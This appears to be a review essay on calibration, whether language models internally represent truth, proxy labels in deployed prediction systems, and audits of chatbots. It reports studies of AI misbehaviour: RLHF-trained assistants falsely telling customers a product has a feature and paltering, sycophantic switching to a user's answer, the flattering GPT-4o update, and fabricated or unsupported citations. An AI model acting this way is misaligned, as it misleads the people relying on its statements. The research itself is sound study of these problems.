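Even with a proper score, a detail of the training algorithm can make a model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's sampled forecasts are all close to 70%. The Brier score rewards the higher forecasts more if the event happens and the lower ones more if it doesn't. The downward pull is 7/3 as strong as the upward pull but occurs only 3/7 as often, so the two balance. However, the original version of GRPO divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, which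 makes the two pulls equally strong. Because the upward pull occurs more often, the forecasts then drift towards 100%.

The effect is the same as using absolute error. Bereket and Leskovec described this overconfidence in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025). Tan and colleagues left the division out of their training, as did Agnihotri and Kapoor.

Real outcomes are also a slow and noisy training signal. If each event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier loss only 0.01 lower than one who says 60%, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions. Many forecasting questions are not independent, since one election or recession can settle dozens of them at once.

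Developers can't avoid the wait simply by using old questions. A model whose training text includes reports of an event may recall the outcome instead of forecasting it. The questions must therefore concern events after that text was collected, and any news supplied must predate the outcome. The questions also need clear answers by a fixed date. "Will this company report a loss in its next accounts?" meets this requirement. "Is this headache caused by stress?" usually doesn't, because nobody records the true cause. A model that learns to forecast elections well may still be poorly calibrated about medicine. If people act on its published forecasts, the incentives to manipulate outcomes return.

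### What developers report about their own models

Published evidence about these effects in leading commercial models is thin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the technical reports or system cards for nine recent model families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. These documents describe a model's tests and safety measures. All nine covered dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration, although OpenAI had reported it for GPT-4 in 2023. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call their review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The review dates from around May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

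The cost of measuring calibration is unlikely to explain the omission. A developer needs only a confidence figure for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is right, and most benchmarks in these reports already include that judgement. Outside testers can measure errors and abstentions, as Artificial Analysis does, and can ask a model how sure it is. But to find out how feedback training changed a model's confidence, they would need to test the version from before that training, which companies seldom release.

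## Whether language models hold an estimate of what is true

Training rewards a language model only for its outputs, such as predicted text, approved replies or correct answers. The model might still compute whether a statement is true, because that would help it predict what people write. Alternatively, it might represent only what people tend to say, which matches the truth wherever most people are right.

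### Why predicting text might require the truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, start from the idea that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. Suppose that half of all documents give only correct birthplaces, and the other half give only wrong ones, each picked at random from nine alternatives. A model that does not use this pattern gives the correct place a probability of 50% and each wrong place about 5.6%, for an average logarithmic loss of 1.79 per birthplace. A model that compares the first birthplace in a document with what it has memorised can identify the kind of document, which reduces its average loss on the later birthplaces to 1.10.

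Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small network on text with this property. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, then took much longer to learn to separate true statements from false ones, which further reduced its loss. They also found evidence of the same pattern in ordinary pretrained models.

This argument doesn't fully rule out the rival view. The loss rewards the model for recognising which statements occur together, and a mistake that careful writers share will occur among their true statements. Unlike random errors, which are hard to predict, a shared mistake is as predictable as a fact. The model could therefore end up estimating what careful writers would say rather than what is true.

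*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test that separates what is true from what sounds true. The prompt contained examples of obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The test claims were either surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or common misconceptions. A model that has learned only to recognise what sounds true will do badly on these. During pretraining, the model switched back and forth between following the truth and following what sounded true, rather than improving steadily, so which one it followed could depend on when training stopped.

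### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions and then judge whether each answer was true. The probability a model gave to "True", which they called P(True), helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones in trivia, arithmetic and computer code, and larger models did better. The models tended to overrate the plausibility of their own answers, and P(True) was well calibrated only when the prompt included worked examples. The judgements also improved when a model was shown several of its own answers to the question before judging one of them.

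Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia alone, this estimate still helped identify the mathematics and coding questions a model could answer, but it was poorly calibrated on them. The estimate rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question. A model could make such predictions by learning which questions are hard for everyone, so they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's. This suggests that the models had some information about their own knowledge, though the effect was small.

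Later tests, including Moon's on obscure subjects, found similar limits. Scale Labs' *SciPredict* asked frontier models to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were about as accurate as human experts, but they were poor at recognising which of their predictions were reliable.

Kadavath and colleagues point out that "true" in their questions means true according to people. Good P(True) results on trivia therefore don't show whether a model is estimating what is true or what people accept as true, because the two are almost always the same on trivia.

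### How a truth probe works

Researchers can also look for an estimate of truth inside the model. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token. A linear probe is a simple formula used to predict from one such list whether the sentence is true.

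Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard procedure. They feed the model many statements already labelled true or false and record the activations h at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. They subtract the average activations, μ, and fit a list of weights w so that

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−w·(h − μ))

matches the labels as closely as possible. The model's own parameters stay fixed. The weights w define a "truth direction", and statements whose activations lie further along it get a higher probability of being true. The usual test is the probe's discrimination between new true and false statements.

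Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, applied probes to simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. Probes trained on one topic often worked on others. To test whether the model used the information the probes found, Marks and Tegmark gave it the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true, but replaced some of its activations with those recorded when the city was Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement moved the model's answer towards "TRUE".

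### The objection from correlation

A probe finds whatever separates the true statements from the false ones, and this may only be correlated with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that earlier probes built by Azaria and Mitchell failed on statements containing the word "not".

| Statement | True? | City and country associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
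| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

A probe trained only on statements like the top two could be detecting either truth or the association between the names, since both would fit the labels perfectly. If it detects association, it will get both of the bottom two wrong.

Marks and Tegmark replied with data in which true statements are not always the more likely text. In their largest model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for statements about cities, but −0.63 for the same statements negated with "not". A probe that works on both sets must therefore detect something other than likely text. They also found that larger models represented truth more generally. In a model with 13 billion parameters, the direction separating true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction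 for "x is smaller than y". In a model with 70 billion parameters, the direction was the same for both.

Poulis and colleagues found that the result also depends on the layer. They trained probes on statements like the top two in the table, and from the fourth layer onwards these were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements, the discrimination of probes from layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement. Apparently the early layers represent something like association, and the model computes something closer to truth later. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly attributes failures on negation more to the model under study than to the probe.

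This answers the objection for simple facts, but it is less convincing when the model has to work something out, such as whether exactly two cities on a list of five are in Germany. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions for such counting tasks and for arithmetic appeared only in later layers, and that probes trained on simple facts worked poorly on these tasks.

### Errors that probes miss

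In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. The researchers then tested the probes on sycophantic answers. The model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, first answered a science or mathematics question without any context, then received the same question from a user who claimed expertise and proposed a different answer. The probes barely detected when the model switched to the user's answer, with discrimination of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

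A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so the activations contain a signal common to these cases, even though a probe trained on plain facts doesn't detect it. But the combined probe's training data included sycophantic answers, so its success does not show that it would detect an unfamiliar form of deception.

Feedback training may be part of the reason. Probes trained on plain statements had a discrimination of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the model before feedback training, and 0.62 in the model after it. Ying and colleagues also changed the model's activations along the directions they had found. Moving them along a direction specific to one type of statement raised the model's confidence in correct answers, but moving them along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The model may therefore represent truth in general without using that representation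 to produce its answers.

Researchers disagree about how general these signals are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks have almost unrelated weights, and argues against a universal truth direction. Ying and colleagues think such comparisons can mislead, because most of the thousands of numbers in a model's activations barely vary, so differences in the weights probes assign to them have little effect. When they gave more importance to directions in which the activations vary more, the similarity between two probes predicted almost perfectly how well one would work on the other's data.

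Other probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct. According to *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), information about correctness is concentrated in certain tokens of the answer, and a model may encode the right answer internally while consistently giving a wrong one. The paper's probes did not generalise to other datasets.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives a plausible explanation for some of the failures. It argues that the activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. On Llama, detectors had a discrimination of 0.86 to 0.93 when a false answer had little connection to what the model had learned about the subject, but only 0.48 to 0.69 when the model produced the false answer through the same kind of recall as a true one. Hu and colleagues' questions about similar scientists seem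 to have produced errors of the second kind, so probes may miss many of the errors that sound most reasonable.

Contested claims are harder still. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial statements, and Ying and colleagues used ethical judgements that people generally accept. If the labels on the training statements follow accepted opinion, a probe that detects accepted opinion will score as well as one that detects truth. A standard probe also must classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has no information about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third label, "neither", for such cases.

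### Whether language models are indifferent to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that this describes language models better than "hallucination" does, because the models' purpose is to produce convincing text rather than to convey facts. They call bullshit soft if the speaker is indifferent to the truth, and hard if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what they are doing. They hold that language models produce at least the soft kind.

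Others disagree about who or what is responsible for this indifference to truth. Bergstrom and Ogbunu argued in 2023 that a model has no beliefs, so the charge depends on what its designers intended. *The Polite Liar* (2025) blames the reward used in feedback training. If a model without access to a calendar answers "The meeting is at 3 PM", the wording implies that it is in a position to know. The paper argues that feedback training encourages such answers by rewarding politeness regardless of whether the claim is true.

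The main weakness in the case for soft bullshit is that it infers what a model does from the objective it was trained on. A loss that takes no account of truth can still produce a model whose output depends on what is true, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' small network. Researchers can measure how far a model's claims depend on its own estimate of the truth.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a Bullshit Index for this. For each statement, they record the probability p that the model gives to its being true when asked in a multiple-choice format, and whether the model claims in its reply that it is true (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The index is

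BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and last, r is 0 and the index is 1. A model that asserts only the last two is a consistent liar, and its index is also 0.01, because its claims still depend on its estimates. An honest mistake does not raise the index either.

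They then tested how feedback training changes a model's claims. In a simulated shop, an assistant had information about a product that the customer could not see. In some cases the product had the feature the customer wanted, in some it lacked the feature, and in others the assistant had no information about the feature. The table shows how often Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters told the customer that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

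| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The cases were equally common, so about 73% of the assistant's positive claims before the training were about products it had been told had the feature, compared with 39% afterwards. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than much more confused about them.

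These results suggest that language models are not all equally indifferent to truth, since the same model's claims followed the facts much more closely before RLHF than after it. But the models were small and older, and the reward strongly favoured pleasing the customer. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, RLHF increased each of four kinds of misleading language by only 8 to 10 percentage points.

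The index measures belief using one of the model's own answers, so it only compares two kinds of output. It also cannot detect paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. In the simulated shop, paltering became the most harmful of the four kinds after RLHF, and the loss to customers associated with it nearly doubled.

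### Separating what people write from what is true

The methods above look for an estimate of truth in models trained for something else. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system, called Scientist AI, to produce that estimate directly. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true.

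In the proposal's training data, measurements, proofs and the results of running computer code appear as facts. Nearly everything else appears as a record that someone claimed X, with details such as the author and date. For each record, the system must also consider the separate statement "X is true", whose truth it doesn't observe. The Predictor estimates how likely that statement is to be true from how well it helps explain all the records and measurements.

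Suppose a supplement has a 20% chance of curing headaches. Its sellers write that it works 95% of the time, whether or not it does. A trial finds no effect 90% of the time if the supplement is useless and 20% of the time if it works. The sellers' claims are equally likely either way, so they leave the probability at 20%. If the trial finds no effect, the probability that the supplement works becomes

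(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5%

The Predictor would then assign a probability of 95% to "the next seller will write that it works" and 5% to "it works". An ordinary language model needs only the first probability to continue a seller's advertisement.

In practice, the Predictor must learn how reliable each source is while it learns the facts. Bengio and colleagues expect it to favour factual explanations because a single fact can explain claims from many sources. But treating a popular mistake as true would explain its repetition just as simply. Only a conflict with measurements or other well-supported statements would count against the mistake, and some popular mistakes may not conflict with either. Bengio and colleagues describe these assumptions as premises that need empirical testing, and they use "honest" in a sense that allows the Predictor to be wrong.

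Training also uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its forecasts, so the Predictor lacks the bank analyst's incentive to manipulate outcomes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved how to get a model to report everything it represents. The Predictor might still contain information that it never expresses in words, and researchers would need something like a probe to find it.

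The case for Scientist AI is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting raw text into facts and claims must achieve, but they do not give a finished method. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to build the system. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. In July 2026, LawZero announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

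## Audits of prediction systems and chatbots in use

Researchers need access to a model's activations to look for an estimate of truth inside it, and companies that sell prediction systems seldom give that access. Outside auditors usually compare a system's output with an independent record, such as blood tests or the documents an answer cites. This can show whether the output means what users think it means. Auditors have more difficulty explaining a mismatch, because they can rarely retrain a system on a different objective to see whether the mismatch disappears. One audit of a health-care algorithm included that test.

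### A health-care score that predicted cost

Health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because this help is expensive, they use algorithms to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They obtained its scores, input data and objective, and the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

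The hospital treated the score as a measure of medical need. It automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. But the algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Its inputs were insurance claims and did not include race.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar medical costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

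The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, the demands of work and distrust of the health system, which can keep even insured patients from getting care. Anyone who forecast spending accurately would therefore have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

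They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Avoidable cost means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
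| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of the three labels, and all three models predicted each outcome reasonably well. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Since the models differed only in their labels, the choice of label must have caused the change.

The manufacturer repeated the audit on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. After adjusting for score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this on existing data and hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product.

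According to the paper's abstract, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second number, the paper's most quoted figure, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until those at the threshold were equally ill, and none of the retrained models came close to it.

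The programme should enrol the people it would help most. Health systems assume that these are the people with the greatest needs, but they can't test that assumption by forecasting illness, so health isn't quite the right target to predict either.

### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and can alert staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic had reported discrimination of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found discrimination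 of 0.63.

At the threshold tested in the Michigan study, Epic's sepsis model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations, and 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis. For every 1,000 hospitalisations, it raised about 180 alerts, of which 22 were correct, and missed another 44 patients with sepsis. Epic told TechTarget that the model was meant to find patients whose sepsis is harder to recognise and whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis in the study were flagged by the model and had not been treated promptly by doctors.

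In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, says Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Hospitals assign these codes when they charge for care, so the codes are a poor guide to when the illness began. Singh did not think, however, that Epic had made a mistake in its own analysis.

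A further problem was that the first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a later study in which the model's accuracy fell to 62% when it used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. With data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, it fell to 53%. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, thought some of the data probably reflected clinicians' own suspicions. Such a model can score well by detecting that staff have begun to treat sepsis, which the staff already know. Epic replied that other organisations with different workflows had reported benefits to patients.

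Epic released a second version in 2022. Its label is Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of organ failure and orders for cultures and antibiotics, and hospitals can train the model on their own records. Epic reported discrimination of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the results of an outside test were broadly similar. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems and found 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Epic changed the label, the algorithm and the training data together, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the label.

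With the alert threshold for Epic's sepsis score set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the flagged encounters still did not involve sepsis. A hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. Epic advises against relying on the score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria before they had a usable score.

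The sepsis model's score runs from 0 to 100, so a nurse could easily mistake it for a percentage. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. In their study of nine hospitals, a threshold of 9 best balanced missed cases against false alarms, and 11.4% of the encounters it flagged involved sepsis. The figures also depend on how sepsis is defined. Of the 198,494 encounters in the study, 5,832 met the Sepsis-3 definition and 2,366 met one based on a federal measure of hospital quality.

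The Sepsis-3 definition is itself a proxy, because a patient with sepsis is recorded as not having it if nobody orders cultures and antibiotics. An alert could also prompt the orders that make it count as correct, although Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after hospitals adopted the new version. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicts the label a few hours ahead could therefore still alert staff later than these clinicians would have started treatment.

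### Arrests in place of offences

Many American courts use scores that estimate a defendant's risk of committing another crime. One of the best known is COMPAS, from a company formerly called Northpointe. Nobody has a record of every offence, so the developers built its general recidivism scale to predict a new arrest within two years. But arrests depend on policing as well as on the defendant's behaviour.

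Suppose that 1,000 people return from prison to each of two neighbourhoods, and 300 in each commit another offence. The police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood (150) and a quarter in the second (75). A model that minimises a proper loss on these arrest records will estimate risks of 15% and 7.5%. A judge who reads these as risks of reoffending will think people from the first neighbourhood are twice as likely to reoffend, although the true risk is 30% in both. If the police respond by sending more patrols to the first neighbourhood and then arrest 70% of its offenders, retraining will raise the estimated risk there to 21%, and the model will still be calibrated to the arrest records.

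In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not later charged with a new offence, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) cites proofs that a score cannot be calibrated for both groups and also have equal error rates, except in special cases.

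Suppose a tool rates people in two groups of 1,000 as being at high or low risk of rearrest. It rates 500 people as high risk in the first group and 200 in the second. In each group, 60% of those rated high risk are rearrested, compared with 20% of those rated low risk.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rearrested | 400 | 280 |
| Not rearrested | 600 | 720 |
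| Rated high risk but not rearrested | 200 | 80 |
| Share of those not rearrested who were rated high risk | 33% | 11% |

A high rating means the same thing in both groups, yet people in the first group who stay out of trouble are three times as likely to receive one. So both sides in the COMPAS dispute described a real property of the scores. But both relied on police records for the outcome, so neither calculation could reveal a gap between arrests and offences. Loftus and colleagues note that a system can meet either standard of fairness and still preserve a bias in the outcome.

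The gap between recorded crime and actual offending probably varies with the type of crime. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national survey. The survey suggested that drug use was spread across the city and was similar among Black and White residents. When they ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on the police records, it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents. Skeem and Lowenkamp argued the same year that arrests measure offending more reliably for violent crime, which would make a score that predicts violent-crime arrests less distorted than one that predicts any arrest.

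### Whether to base decisions on individual predictions

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue that such problems are too common to treat as faults of particular products. They examined systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and decide how to treat that person based on the prediction. For eight consequential examples, including COMPAS, they compared the developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency with a list of recurring problems.

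The label a system is trained to predict may not match what the decision-maker cares about, the population may change, and an accurate forecast may not show which decision would help. Wang and colleagues add that many social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. In a test published in 2020, 160 research teams used thousands of facts about families to predict how the children's lives would turn out. The best models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. People also find it difficult to challenge a score, and may change their behaviour to get a better one without changing what it was supposed to measure. Wang and colleagues conclude that these problems are hard to fix by redesigning a system, and that developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it.

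One argument for using prediction systems is that the alternative, unaided human judgement, has many of the same faults. A judge cannot observe unrecorded offences either. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, simulated bail decisions in New York City using an algorithm that ranked defendants by predicted risk. They estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Their main measure of "crime" was failure to appear in court, which courts record directly, making it a much better training label than arrests.

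The health-care audit also offers some support for this reply. Doctors made many of the final decisions about enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if the programme had chosen those with the most predicted chronic conditions. The doctors had seen the cost-based score, so this comparison doesn't test their unaided judgement, but they corrected much less of the score's bias than predicting chronic conditions instead of cost would have.

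The reply is persuasive where the recorded outcome is close to the one that matters. It is much weaker for arrests, because an algorithm that predicts arrests better than a judge may not be better at identifying dangerous people. Simple rules are also an alternative to algorithms, alongside human judgement. For example, a court could release everyone charged with certain minor offences, and a health system could enrol everyone with a particular combination of illnesses. A fair comparison would include rules like these and measure what happened to the people affected.

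### Engagement and stated preferences

Social networks choose which posts to show by predicting how users will respond. In spring 2023, Twitter (now X) published the weights it gave to different responses. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, whether the reply was friendly or angry. The formula does not measure whether people are glad to see the posts they engage with, though the company may reasonably hope that they are.

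In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) checked whether Twitter users wanted to see the kind of posts its algorithm chose for them. In February 2023 they collected posts the algorithm had chosen for several hundred users, and the most recent posts from the accounts those users followed. The users rated both sets without knowing which was which, and said whether they wanted to see posts like these.

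Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed. Users reported that the algorithm's selection made them feel worse about their political opponents. They liked its choices slightly better overall but did not prefer its political posts. The engagement objective therefore matched users' stated wishes fairly well for some material but poorly for politics.

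The two feeds differed in more than their objective, since the algorithm could include posts from accounts that a user didn't follow. Milli and colleagues came closer to isolating the objective in a second comparison, where they ranked the posts they had already collected by users' own ratings. This feed had less anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced users' existing views, since people tended to give lower ratings to posts from the other side. Users' stated preferences are also a proxy, and a feed that satisfies those preferences may leave users less well informed.

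### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model praised poor ideas, and a user who asked for an opinion on a business plan would naturally have taken the praise as an assessment of the plan. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

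OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), describes an update to ChatGPT that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and included fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

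A modest change in weights can have this effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 0.5 points higher. If the main reward has a weight of 80% and user ratings 20%, the candid reply scores 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14 points higher overall. At 60% and 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02 points higher, so training reinforces flattery even though the main reward still has more weight.

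The checks before release had similar weaknesses. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

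The episode is consistent with the experiments in which rewarding approval increased sycophancy, and the explanation comes from people who could see the training process. But OpenAI had made several changes at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the user ratings, so how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy is unknown.

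### News answers and legal research

People who audit chatbots' factual answers usually have even less information about how the systems were trained. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 2,700 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news.

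In the study, 45% of the AI assistants' answers had at least one significant problem of any kind, including missing context and poor sourcing. Significant sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, affected 31% of answers, and significant accuracy problems affected 20%. The study became known for the claim in the BBC's headline that AI assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time, but an answer could be factually correct and still count towards that figure. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

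Serious factual problems in one answer in five is still a high rate for a news service. In separate BBC research, just over a third of British adults said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. The assistants declined only about one question in 200, so users seldom got a warning that an answer might be unreliable. The study didn't include summaries written by people, so it doesn't show how many significant problems the same journalists would have found in them.

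AI legal research tools search a database of cases and laws before answering, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such tools on about 200 legal questions for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than 17% of questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database.

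The database clearly helped, but a link to a real case doesn't prove that the case supports the answer. A lawyer who checks only that the case exists could miss the error. Some false citations in court filings are easier to catch because the cases don't exist.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured these two kinds of error separately. Its benchmark has 950 starting questions about law, medical guidelines, academic research and computer code, including legal questions taken from Magesh and colleagues. The chatbot must cite sources for its factual claims, and another language model asks it two follow-up questions in each conversation. An automated judge then searches for the cited sources and reads them, including PDF files.

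The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of 30.2%, averaged over the four subjects. In law, medicine and research, the rate is the share of checked claims that had a faulty reference or went beyond what the cited source supports. In computer code, it is the share of whole replies with at least one invented package, function or similar error. A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so the figure does not mean that 30% of the model's answers were false. Fan and colleagues also chose difficult questions, many on obscure subjects, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

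The table shows the results for research questions. GPT-5.2 was set to reason before answering.

| Model | Faulty references, without → with search | Content the source doesn't support, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

Search removed most of the faulty references, but many claims still went beyond their sources. With search on, about 7% of Claude's references were faulty, while about 30% of its claims lacked support in the work cited. This is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. In some areas error rates rose with search, from 25.7% to 29.0% for Claude on computer code and from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 on legal questions.

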